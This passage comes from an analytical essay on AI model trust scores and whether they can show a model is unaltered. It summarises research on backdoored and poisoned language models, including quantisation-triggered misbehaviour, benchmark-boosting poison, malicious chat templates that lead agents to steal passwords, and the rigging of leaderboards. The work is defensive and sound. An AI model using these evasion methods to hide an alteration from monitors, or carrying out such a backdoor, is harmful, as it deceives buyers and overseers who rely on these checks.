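Many models lack results on some benchmarks. Credo AI estimates a missing result from those of models that scored similarly on other benchmarks. If the legal test result were missing in this example, 80% of the weight in the capability score would apply to an estimate. Credo AI therefore also publishes a confidence score, based on how complete the results are and how relevant the benchmarks are to the job.

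Eisenberg argues that a missing result used to be suspicious because developers published only their best results, but now it usually means that independent testers haven't tested the model yet. This is a fair reason to estimate the missing result for a well-known model, but a weaker one for a little-known copy that testers may never test.

*Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) reports that RiskRubric runs its own reliability tests, giving each model more than 1,000 prompts to measure how much its answers vary when testers repeat a question. A separate test compares the model's statements with trusted references to see how often it gives false information.

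### Adversarial prompts

RiskRubric also sends each model at least 200 prompts designed to make it misbehave. The security tests check whether prompts can override the model's instructions, get around its safety rules or make it run hostile code. The privacy tests check whether it reveals personal data, and the safety tests check whether it produces harmful content. Reavis (2025) says in *RiskRubric* that the system keeps transcripts of successful attacks, so a security team can see what went wrong and design a defence.

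A success rate alone treats every successful attack as equally serious. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) therefore combines the success rate with the likelihood and impact of each attack. Snyk's *New model risk scoring for AI models in Evo* (2026) describes a similar change to the company's own score, which now runs from 0 to 1,000. For example, suppose one attack produces insults 10% of the time and another steals passwords 2% of the time. If the scorer multiplies each rate by an impact rating of 1 for insults and 10 for stolen passwords, the insults score 0.1 and the stolen passwords score 0.2.

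Two hundred prompts give only a rough measurement. If a model fails half of them, its true failure rate on similar prompts could easily be anywhere from 43% to 57%. If it passes all 200, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The new RiskRubric rules require a testing company's scores to be stable "within reasonable bounds" when it repeats a test, but Catteddu doesn't give a number for those bounds.

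HighFlame's optional behaviour test looks for models fine-tuned to make secret, malicious use of tools such as a web browser. The quick version measures the probability the model assigns to each of about 75 malicious strings. A string from the poisoned training data should be far more probable in the altered model than in a clean one, and one of HighFlame's examples shows a ratio of 342.5. The test also gives the model ordinary tasks that require tools and checks for unexpected actions.

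Users can make this test more accurate by supplying a clean reference model. That makes it the closest of these vendors' measurements to a direct test for alteration, but it is still in beta. The probability test also depends on the list containing something close to what the attacker used in training.

### How the results become one score

Most trust scores are weighted averages. If s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are the results of n checks and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are their weights, then the score is

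T = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

The *AI trust score* from Collibra, a data-management software company, uses this form. The customer sets the weights, and a factor with a weight of 0 does not count. Two customers could therefore get different trust scores from the same evidence.

Endor Labs averages the factors within each category, then adds up the category scores using weights that its documentation doesn't disclose. If the four categories had equal weights and a fifth of the security score depended on one check, failing that check completely would lower the total by only 5 points out of 100.

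RiskRubric does publish its weights, listed here from the largest in the first version to the smallest:

| Category | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% |
| Safety | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | Removed |
| Excessive agency (whether a system exceeds its permitted role) | Not included | 16% |

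An average can hide a bad result when good results elsewhere offset it. Suppose model A scores 80 in every category, while model B scores 20 for security and 100 for everything else. With the first version's weights, both get 80 overall. With the second version's weights, A still gets 80 but B gets 84, so the model with very poor security scores higher. The second version also adjusts for the type of system, which could change these totals.

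HighFlame adds up problems instead of averaging results, so lower scores are better:

score = 100 × critical + 50 × high + 10 × medium + 2 × low + 1 × informational.

One critical finding gives 100 points, and so do two high findings or ten medium ones, so the score alone can't distinguish these cases. HighFlame reduces this problem by assigning a separate risk level. Any critical finding makes the model "Critical", while the other two combinations make it "Medium". A buyer should therefore look at the risk level before the score. Even a "Safe" model can have up to four low-severity findings.

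Endor Labs' rules can leave a problem out of the score before any averaging. If a model has pickle files, risky Keras files and executable files, the rules penalise it only for the pickle files. If a publisher added an executable to a repository that already contained pickle files, this part of the score would stay the same.

NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, a set of slides about AI evaluation, suggests treating a score as a tree. The overall result is at the root, and the branches lead to separate results for qualities such as safety and reliability, then to the tests behind them. The summary at each level can be a chart or a short text instead of an average. A buyer who sees the whole tree can find a weak security result that isn't visible in the overall number.

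RiskRubric's new confidence index depends on how many separate testing companies contributed to a score, which makes it less helpful than its name suggests. Three companies that used similar prompts would probably miss the same problems, yet their agreement would raise the index.

### Who pays for the scores

Buyers can read many of these scores for free. Credo AI ranks models by industry on a public site and planned to add the scores to the governance software it sells. HighFlame has put its leaderboard and Palisade's code online. Endor Labs shows its scores to customers in its security product. RiskRubric's basic ratings are free, and Sima said full test data would become available later to enterprise users.

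The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit, but it depends on companies with products to sell. It created RiskRubric with Noma Security, Harmonic and Haize Labs. In the launch announcement, *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard*, a Noma employee promoted the company's platform as a way to deal with the risks the ratings identify.

The Alliance planned to launch the second version in the third quarter of 2026. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026) names Deloitte Italy, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk as the companies chosen to run the tests. Tarre (2026), in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*, reports that Tumeryk's chief executive also co-wrote the paper setting out the new version, so one of the companies producing the scores helped to design them.

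The new rules address part of this conflict by requiring a testing company to keep its raw results for audit and to disclose when it is scoring its own or an affiliate's product. Catteddu's list of the rules includes no requirement for the company to disclose that it sells protection against the risks it reports.

### What each score refers to

A score is easier to interpret if the buyer knows which copy of a model the vendor examined. The table compares what the vendors disclose.

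| Score | Main evidence | What the vendor examines | How often | Does the score specify a digest? | Does the vendor claim to detect alteration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs | Reputation and file names | A Hugging Face repository | Continuously, as of 2024 | No | Not in its current documentation |
| Credo AI | Other organisations' benchmarks | A named model | As new results arrive | No | No, it claims to help with model selection |
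| RiskRubric | Reliability tests, adversarial prompts and documentation | A model, through its weights or a provider's service | Monthly or daily, depending on the source | Not in the published rules | No, it claims to rate risk |
| HighFlame | File scans, with optional behaviour tests | Model files | No schedule given | No, though Palisade can check signatures separately | Yes, it lists tampering indicators |

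VentureBeat reported in 2024 that Endor Labs continuously scanned for "model updates or alterations". This probably means the company rescored a model when its repository changed, which is different from testing whether a copy matches the developer's release.

RiskRubric's update schedule is also unclear. Sima's announcement says the models are "refreshed monthly", while the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) says each is scored daily. Both could be true if the Alliance updates the list of models once a month and the scores every day.

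HighFlame is the only one of the four whose published claims cover tampering. The company also cautions on its leaderboard that a model's security can change when somebody updates or redistributes it. Without a digest, a buyer can't tell from the score whether that has happened since the scan.

### The case for scoring

The vendors mainly argue that buyers can't test every model themselves. Hugging Face lists more than three million, and a single company may receive requests to use dozens. Sima describes engineers waiting for approval while security staff decide by guesswork.

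Sharing test results saves effort. If 100 companies each ran RiskRubric's 1,200 prompts on the same 40 models, they would send 4.8 million prompts, while a single organisation that published its results would send only 48,000. Small companies would benefit most, because many have nobody who knows how to design such tests.

A common scale also makes decisions more consistent. Without one, a team might approve a model that another team in the same company rejects, because the two teams asked different questions. In Reavis's example, a developer wants to add a new model to a customer chatbot. The security team checks whether the model meets the company's minimum scores for reliability and privacy, then adds safeguards for its weaknesses, such as closer monitoring if its transparency score is low.

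Trust scores work best for models tested under the conditions in which the company will use them. Snyk's *Why we rebuilt Evo AI model risk scoring* argues that a score that ignores how a company will use the model is "a guess", because a coding agent faces different attacks from a customer chatbot. Snyk sells a score that accounts for use, but the point is sound, and Credo AI weights its benchmarks by use for much the same reason. The drawback is that a model no longer has one score that every buyer can use to compare it with others.

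A company can keep most of the benefit of a common scale by setting a minimum for each category instead of for the total. In the earlier example, if the minimum security score were 60, model A would pass and model B would fail, whichever version of RiskRubric's weights the company used.

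## Whether a trust score can show that a model is unaltered

A company may approve a model partly because of its trust score, see the same score next to the model's name six months later, and conclude that nobody has tampered with its copy. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The vendor computed the score on the file that the company now runs.
2. The alteration that the company fears would change something the score measures.
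3. The resulting change in the score would be larger than its normal variation.
4. The vendor is competent and has no stake in the result.

If all four hold, an unchanged score rules out the feared alteration, but not every other one. For example, if a score always fell when a model lost its refusals, an unchanged score would show that the refusals were intact, but the model could still have a backdoor.

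### Whether the score belongs to the file in use

Scores usually identify a model by name, and one name can cover many files. None of the four vendors' scores described earlier specifies a digest to identify the file. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies themselves rarely record how models change after download, so they can do little to confirm what they are running.

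Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, measured how well scores carry over from one release to the next. Their audit, published in July, covered three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave all twelve models 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, social bias and safety. They asked every question with three prompt templates and averaged the results.

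From one generation to the next, a model's score on a benchmark rose or fell by 8.00 percentage points on average. To estimate how much of this could be chance, the researchers simulated models whose true pass rates never changed. The simulated scores moved by 2.22 points on average, so the real changes were 3.6 times as large. Nearly half of the real changes were declines. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%.

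Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions, and two of those used labels the researchers derived by a rule, so these scores aren't comparable with published ones. The simulation treated a model's results on the three templates as independent, although all three used the same questions. The ratio of 3.6 is therefore a rough guide to size and not a test of significance. No model had more than 12 billion weights.

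Large changes between generations are unsurprising, because developers alter the training data and sometimes the size of the model. Even among models that stayed the same size, the average change was 7.68 points. The audit is good evidence that an old score is a poor guide to a new release. It is not evidence that scores detect tampering, because someone who plants a backdoor wants the model's ordinary answers to stay the same, while developers release a new generation to change them.

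A trust score measured at full precision may also not apply to a quantised version of the same model, because some malicious models misbehave only after quantisation. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *Mind the Gap* on three models and nine common types of GGUF quantisation. Quantisation raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, the rate of inserting the attacker's chosen content by 85.0 points, and the rate of refusing harmless requests by 30.1 points. A vendor that scored only the full-precision weights would have missed this misbehaviour, but tests on the quantised file could have revealed it, because it needed no trigger beyond quantisation.

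The simplest remedy is for vendors to publish the digest of the files they tested. Fan and colleagues recommend publishing it with the date of the test. But a company can then confirm that it has the files the vendor tested by checking them against the digest, without using the score. Users also don't need a score to check a developer's signature, which Google says lets them verify that they have exactly the model the developer created.

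Frequent rescoring doesn't replace the digest. If a vendor updates its score whenever a repository changes, the displayed score applies to the newest version, while the company may be running a copy it saved months ago. The company could have its own copy rescored. It would then know which file the score describes, but would still need to establish whether the tests could detect an alteration.

### Whether the tests would detect the alteration

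A backdoor may leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes models that learned to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. But when the prompt contained a certain phrase, they agreed with whatever the user suggested. The backdoor worked nearly every time, yet accuracy on prompts without the phrase stayed at about 88%.

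Benchmark scores can even rise when a model acquires a backdoor. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who offer developers training data that improves a benchmark score and also plants a backdoor. They tested all 30 combinations of three tasks, two small models and five ways the data might reach the developer. The benchmark score rose in every combination, and the planted behaviour appeared on 82% to 100% of new prompts that contained the trigger. In one task, the trigger was any text about AI, which the model classified as negative.

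For at least two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned model with one that had received no further training. Training on clean data of the same kind would probably have raised the scores too, so the poison may not have contributed to the gains. A company that investigates only when a score falls would still have missed all 30 of these models, because their scores rose.

In a similar case, described in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model to sort security alerts into malicious and benign, using training data in which they had labelled malicious alerts from a user called Alice as benign. Both poisoned models scored 82.7%, compared with about 18% for the originals, and both dismissed every malicious alert from Alice. Models trained on clean data scored 96% and 86%. A buyer without those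 clean versions for comparison would have seen only a large improvement.

The apparent hidden backdoor may just be the poisoned models calling every alert benign. The original Qwen model scored 17.3% and the poisoned models scored 82.7%. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the original called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models handled malicious alerts from other users, so their results can't rule this out. If the poisoned models did call every alert benign, they were useless, and the accuracy score didn't reveal that either. About 85% of the alerts in the original dataset were benign, so a program that never detected an attack would have scored about 85%.

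Some trust scores cover more than accuracy. Their vendors also send the model hostile prompts, scan its files or look for odd patterns in its weights, so the scores can reflect a wider range of alterations. A model that has lost its safety training will probably fail many hostile prompts, and a file scan may find malicious code that no prompt would reveal.

But each extra test covers only certain alterations. The altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues made passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans, because those scans didn't look for harmful instructions in a template. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about backdoors in general in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research office. They warn that planted backdoors stay dormant in normal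 testing, and that large language models have too many possible text inputs for older detection methods to be practical.

### A change smaller than the noise

Suppose that a trust score is the average of six equally weighted categories. To measure security, the vendor sends the model 1,000 prompts, and the model passes 80% of them. Somebody then adds a backdoor that responds to one prompt in a million of the kind the vendor uses. The chance that the test contains even one such prompt is

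1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

If the trigger appears once and turns a pass into a failure, the security result falls by 0.1 points and the total by a sixth of that, or about 0.017 points.

The security result would also vary if the vendor drew a different 1,000 prompts from the same source. The typical size of this sampling error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

The single failure is therefore about a thirteenth of the normal variation in the security result. If the vendor tested the model twice with different prompts, the second result would have to be about 3.5 points lower before chance became an unlikely explanation. A drop that large would take 35 more failures and would lower the total by less than 0.6 points.

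An unchanged score should also barely change a company's estimate of how likely this backdoor is. If the company estimated before the test that one in 1,000 copies had the backdoor, its estimate after an unchanged score should be about one in 1,001. The vendor would need to send about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of including the trigger, and RiskRubric sends about 1,200.

Even much larger differences can be hard to detect in published experiments. In *BadEngram* (2026), a clean model answered 87% of 100 factual questions correctly and a backdoored copy answered 84%. With so few questions, a three-point gap is well within sampling error. If each model had answered its own random set of questions, a gap of that size would have been statistically significant only with about 1,050 questions per model.

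The vendor can avoid most of this noise by sending the same prompts every time and making the model always choose its most probable token. If the software is also unchanged, one different answer may be enough to reveal an alteration. This is a good method, but it compares individual answers, so the vendor no longer needs the score. It also doesn't make the trigger any more likely to appear among the 1,000 prompts, and reusing the same prompts gives attackers more time to learn them.

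### Whether to rely on the scorer

A vendor may gain from finding many problems if it also sells protection, or from finding few if model developers pay it. Either kind of vendor also benefits if customers think its score covers more than it does. That conflict of interest matters most when a customer treats a score as proof that a model is unaltered, more than the other two do.

Auditors in other industries also face conflicts of interest, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) borrows some of their solutions. The paper covers audits of leading AI companies, not scores for open models, but most of its proposals would suit both. Auditors would list their conflicts in a public register and disclose any financial or advisory ties. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, and auditors could sell those companies fewer other services. The paper accepts that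 independent auditors may be profit-making firms. Under similar rules, a trust-score vendor might have to choose between scoring a developer's models and selling that developer a security product.

An honest scorer can still get the wrong result if developers train models to pass its tests. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many parts of a public benchmark a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They treated the leaderboard as an election in which each part of the benchmark is a voter, and training on that part is a bribe. They repeated the calculation for every model on two leaderboards:

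| Benchmark | Median number of parts needed when the leaderboard averages scores | Median number needed when it counts how often a model beats the others |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 16 (28%) | 44.5 (78%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks | 13 (54%) | 22 (92%) |

Most trust scores are averages, which Gordienko and colleagues found much easier to manipulate than a count of wins. Their calculation assumes that training a model on one part of the average doesn't affect its results on the others. Altering an existing model without lowering its score is also easier than reaching first place, because the attacker only has to regain any points lost through the alteration.

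A high position on a leaderboard isn't a sign of a careful publisher either. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined 789 models that had competed on Hugging Face's main leaderboard by June 2024. Only 8.7% had documentation of their risks and limitations. After allowing for factors such as model size and the publisher's experience, each one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy was associated with 53.4% lower odds of having this documentation. This is a correlation from an early leaderboard, but it suggests that competing for benchmark results does not encourage publishers to disclose problems.

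*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, concludes that AI needs independent auditors, just as ordinary software has outside researchers and testers who check what vendors claim. It argues that benchmarks are not a solution because developers can easily fine-tune models to pass them. Its claim that nobody has the tools to detect tampering reliably goes too far, since a digest will reveal any change to a file after its release. The claim is much fairer for a model poisoned before release.

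An independent auditor lacks a vendor's motive for bias but, given only the finished weights, is no more likely to find a rare trigger. Semgrep therefore wants developers to let outsiders examine their data, their filters and each stage of training. An auditor with that access could look for poisoned data directly, which nobody can do from a model's answers alone.

### Tests on deliberately altered models

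The best way to test whether a trust score detects alterations would be to alter some models and see whether their scores change. No published study appears to have done this with the scores from Endor Labs, Credo AI, RiskRubric or HighFlame.

The closest comparison is a test of file scanners by researchers at eBay. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, built 70 malicious and 65 harmless samples, treating renamed copies of a file as one sample. They ran three free scanners on them:

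| Scanner | Malicious samples flagged | Harmless samples flagged | Samples with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 |
| ModelScan | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 |

ModelScan gave no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious samples. It was right every time it did give one, so a summary of its accuracy would show 100%. A trust score that treated a missing verdict as a pass would make all 48 samples look safe, so a buyer should ask how a score handles checks that fail to finish.

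ModelAudit flagged every malicious sample, but also nearly every harmless one. It flagged the harmless samples because they contained the kind of custom saved objects that could run code in another file. A cautious company might want such a warning, but couldn't use it to tell malicious samples from harmless ones. The three scanners together did no better than ModelAudit alone.

Lan and colleagues tested only pickle and PyTorch files, not safetensors or GGUF, and they were looking for malicious code. Their results therefore don't show whether any product can detect a backdoor in the weights.

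NIST has used a better design to test backdoor detectors. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes how the TrojAI programme ran competitors' detectors on models the competitors had not been given, then published the results. One collection, available through NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, contains 144 models that recognise objects in images, half of which NIST poisoned.

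Vendors of trust scores could take the same kind of test. Even if a vendor flagged all 72 poisoned models in a test of that size, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 4%. The test would also have to use language models, because Reese and colleagues found that a detection method that works on one type of AI often fails on another.

### What a score can do

A trust score is useful for shortlisting models. If a vendor tests each of six categories with 1,000 prompts and a model passes about 80% in each, the sampling error in the total is about 0.5 points. A difference between two models would then have to be about 1.4 points before it was likely to be real. A company can reject a model that is 20 points behind, but it shouldn't choose between models based on a single point.

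Scores can also reveal crude changes, provided the vendor tests the altered copy. Suppose an uploader removes a model's refusals and its safety result drops from 95% to 40%. Even with only 200 prompts, chance could not plausibly explain a 55-point fall. The overall score would fall by about nine points, so a company that looked only at that would probably notice too.

A company can also use a score as a baseline to tell later whether its model has become noticeably worse. It should save the prompts, answers and settings along with the score. If a later score differs, the company can then find out which answers changed. If the score is the same, it can check that improvements in some answers haven't hidden failures in others.

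George Apostolopoulos, an Endor Labs engineer who works on these scores, agrees that they are only a starting point. He told SecurityWeek that tools can help buyers gauge their trust, but that "while you may trust, you must verify."

### What a claim of verification would need

A vendor that wanted to say it had verified a model would have to publish more than a score. Each of the following details closes a gap in the argument from an unchanged score:

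| What the vendor should provide | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| The digest of every file tested | To know that the result applies to the copy in use |
| The date of the test | To know which version of the tests the vendor used, and which attacks were known at the time |
| The exact settings, including precision, chat template, software and scoring rules | To repeat the test without mistaking a change of settings for an alteration |
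| Tests that the vendor keeps secret | To make it harder for anyone to train a model to pass |
| The miss rate on planted alterations, and the false positive rate | To know how much a pass or a failure is worth |

Scoring rules can affect how much models appear to change. Fan and colleagues scored the same answers in two ways, and the average change between generations was 8.00 points when they left out unreadable answers and 8.93 points when they counted them as wrong.

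Secret tests make it harder for outsiders to check a vendor's work. The vendor could publish a cryptographic digest of its prompts when it runs the test and release the prompts once it stops using them. Anyone could then confirm that the vendor had not changed the prompts in the meantime. An auditor could examine them earlier under a confidentiality agreement.

A reasonable claim that buyers could use might read: "On 1 December 2026 we tested the files with these digests at 4-bit precision. In trials on other models, the same tests missed 6 of 100 planted alterations and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 clean copies." With 100 trials, the true miss rate could be as high as about 13%, and the figure would apply only to the kinds of alteration the vendor planted. A test that missed 6% of models with weakened refusals might miss nearly all models with a rare trigger, so the vendor should report a separate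 rate for each kind of alteration.

This sort of claim would be most useful for quantised and fine-tuned copies, since a digest or signature is enough to verify the developer's original file.

### Checks for a quantised fine-tune

Suppose that a company wants to use a 4-bit GGUF file that a stranger made from somebody else's fine-tune of Qwen. The company has to combine several kinds of evidence. It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, and to finish every check that doesn't require running the model before loading it:

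1. **Choose candidates.** Use trust scores to remove clearly unsuitable models, looking at each category as well as the total. Decide now which data and tools the model will need.
2. **Fix the version.** Download one specific revision, keep a copy in the company's own storage, and record the digest of every file. If the uploader has signed the files, check the signature against the uploader's known identity.
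3. **Inspect the files.** Scan them for malicious code and treat an unfinished scan as a failure. Compare the chat template and tokenizer settings with those in Qwen's release, and have somebody explain every difference.
4. **Trace the parents.** Find the full-precision fine-tune and the original Qwen model. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit, which Help Net Security describes, compares two models' designs, tokenizers and weights to determine whether they have a common origin. A match is evidence only of the model's origin.
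5. **Repeat the quantisation.** If the full-precision fine-tune is available, the company can quantise it and use its own file. It then no longer has to trust the stranger who made the GGUF copy, though it still has to trust whoever did the fine-tuning.
6. **Load the model in isolation.** Use a machine with no passwords, company data or internet connection, and watch for unexpected programs and connection attempts.
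7. **Compare behaviour.** Give the same prompts to the quantised file, the full-precision fine-tune and the original Qwen model. Include the company's own documents, code and tasks, and check refusals, the security of any code, and the use of tools.
8. **Search for backdoors.** Run a detector whose developers have tested it on similar models. Investigate any alarm, but don't treat a pass as proof that the model is clean.
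9. **Limit permissions.** Give the model only the access it needs for its job, and require a person to approve payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse.
10. **Keep checking.** Verify the digests whenever the model is loaded, log what it does, and repeat the tests after any change to the weights, template, settings or software.

Loading the model in isolation is worthwhile even after a clean scan. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) detects malicious models by watching what they do when they run, and reports four real pieces of malware among models on Hugging Face. One gave its author remote control of the victim's machine. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of receiving the researchers' report.

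The company should test the quantised file even if it quantised the model itself, because of attacks like the one Egashira and colleagues demonstrated. If the company can't get the full-precision fine-tune, it can't repeat the quantisation or tell which changes the quantisation caused. It would then have good reason to choose another model, unless a bad answer would do little harm.

Limits on permissions are especially important because they still work if every earlier check has missed the alteration. Fogel and colleagues tested altered chat templates on AI agents in 3,868 simulated tasks. When the trigger appeared, the agents misused their tools, and none of the benchmarks' defences against malicious instructions stopped them. Those defences check input from users and documents, but the altered template added its instructions directly to the prompt. In further tests on working agent software,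 the researchers got agents to steal passwords and insert malicious code into a project.

An agent can't send out a password it has never had access to. A model that summarises customer complaints needs to read the complaints and return text, but it doesn't need a web browser, a command line or the rest of the customer database. Without that access, a backdoor could still make the summaries misleading, but it couldn't copy the database to an attacker's server. A coding model is harder to contain, because the code it writes will eventually run somewhere with more access than the model had. Its code should go through the same review and security tests as code from an unfamiliar contributor, and the model should not be able to approve its own changes.
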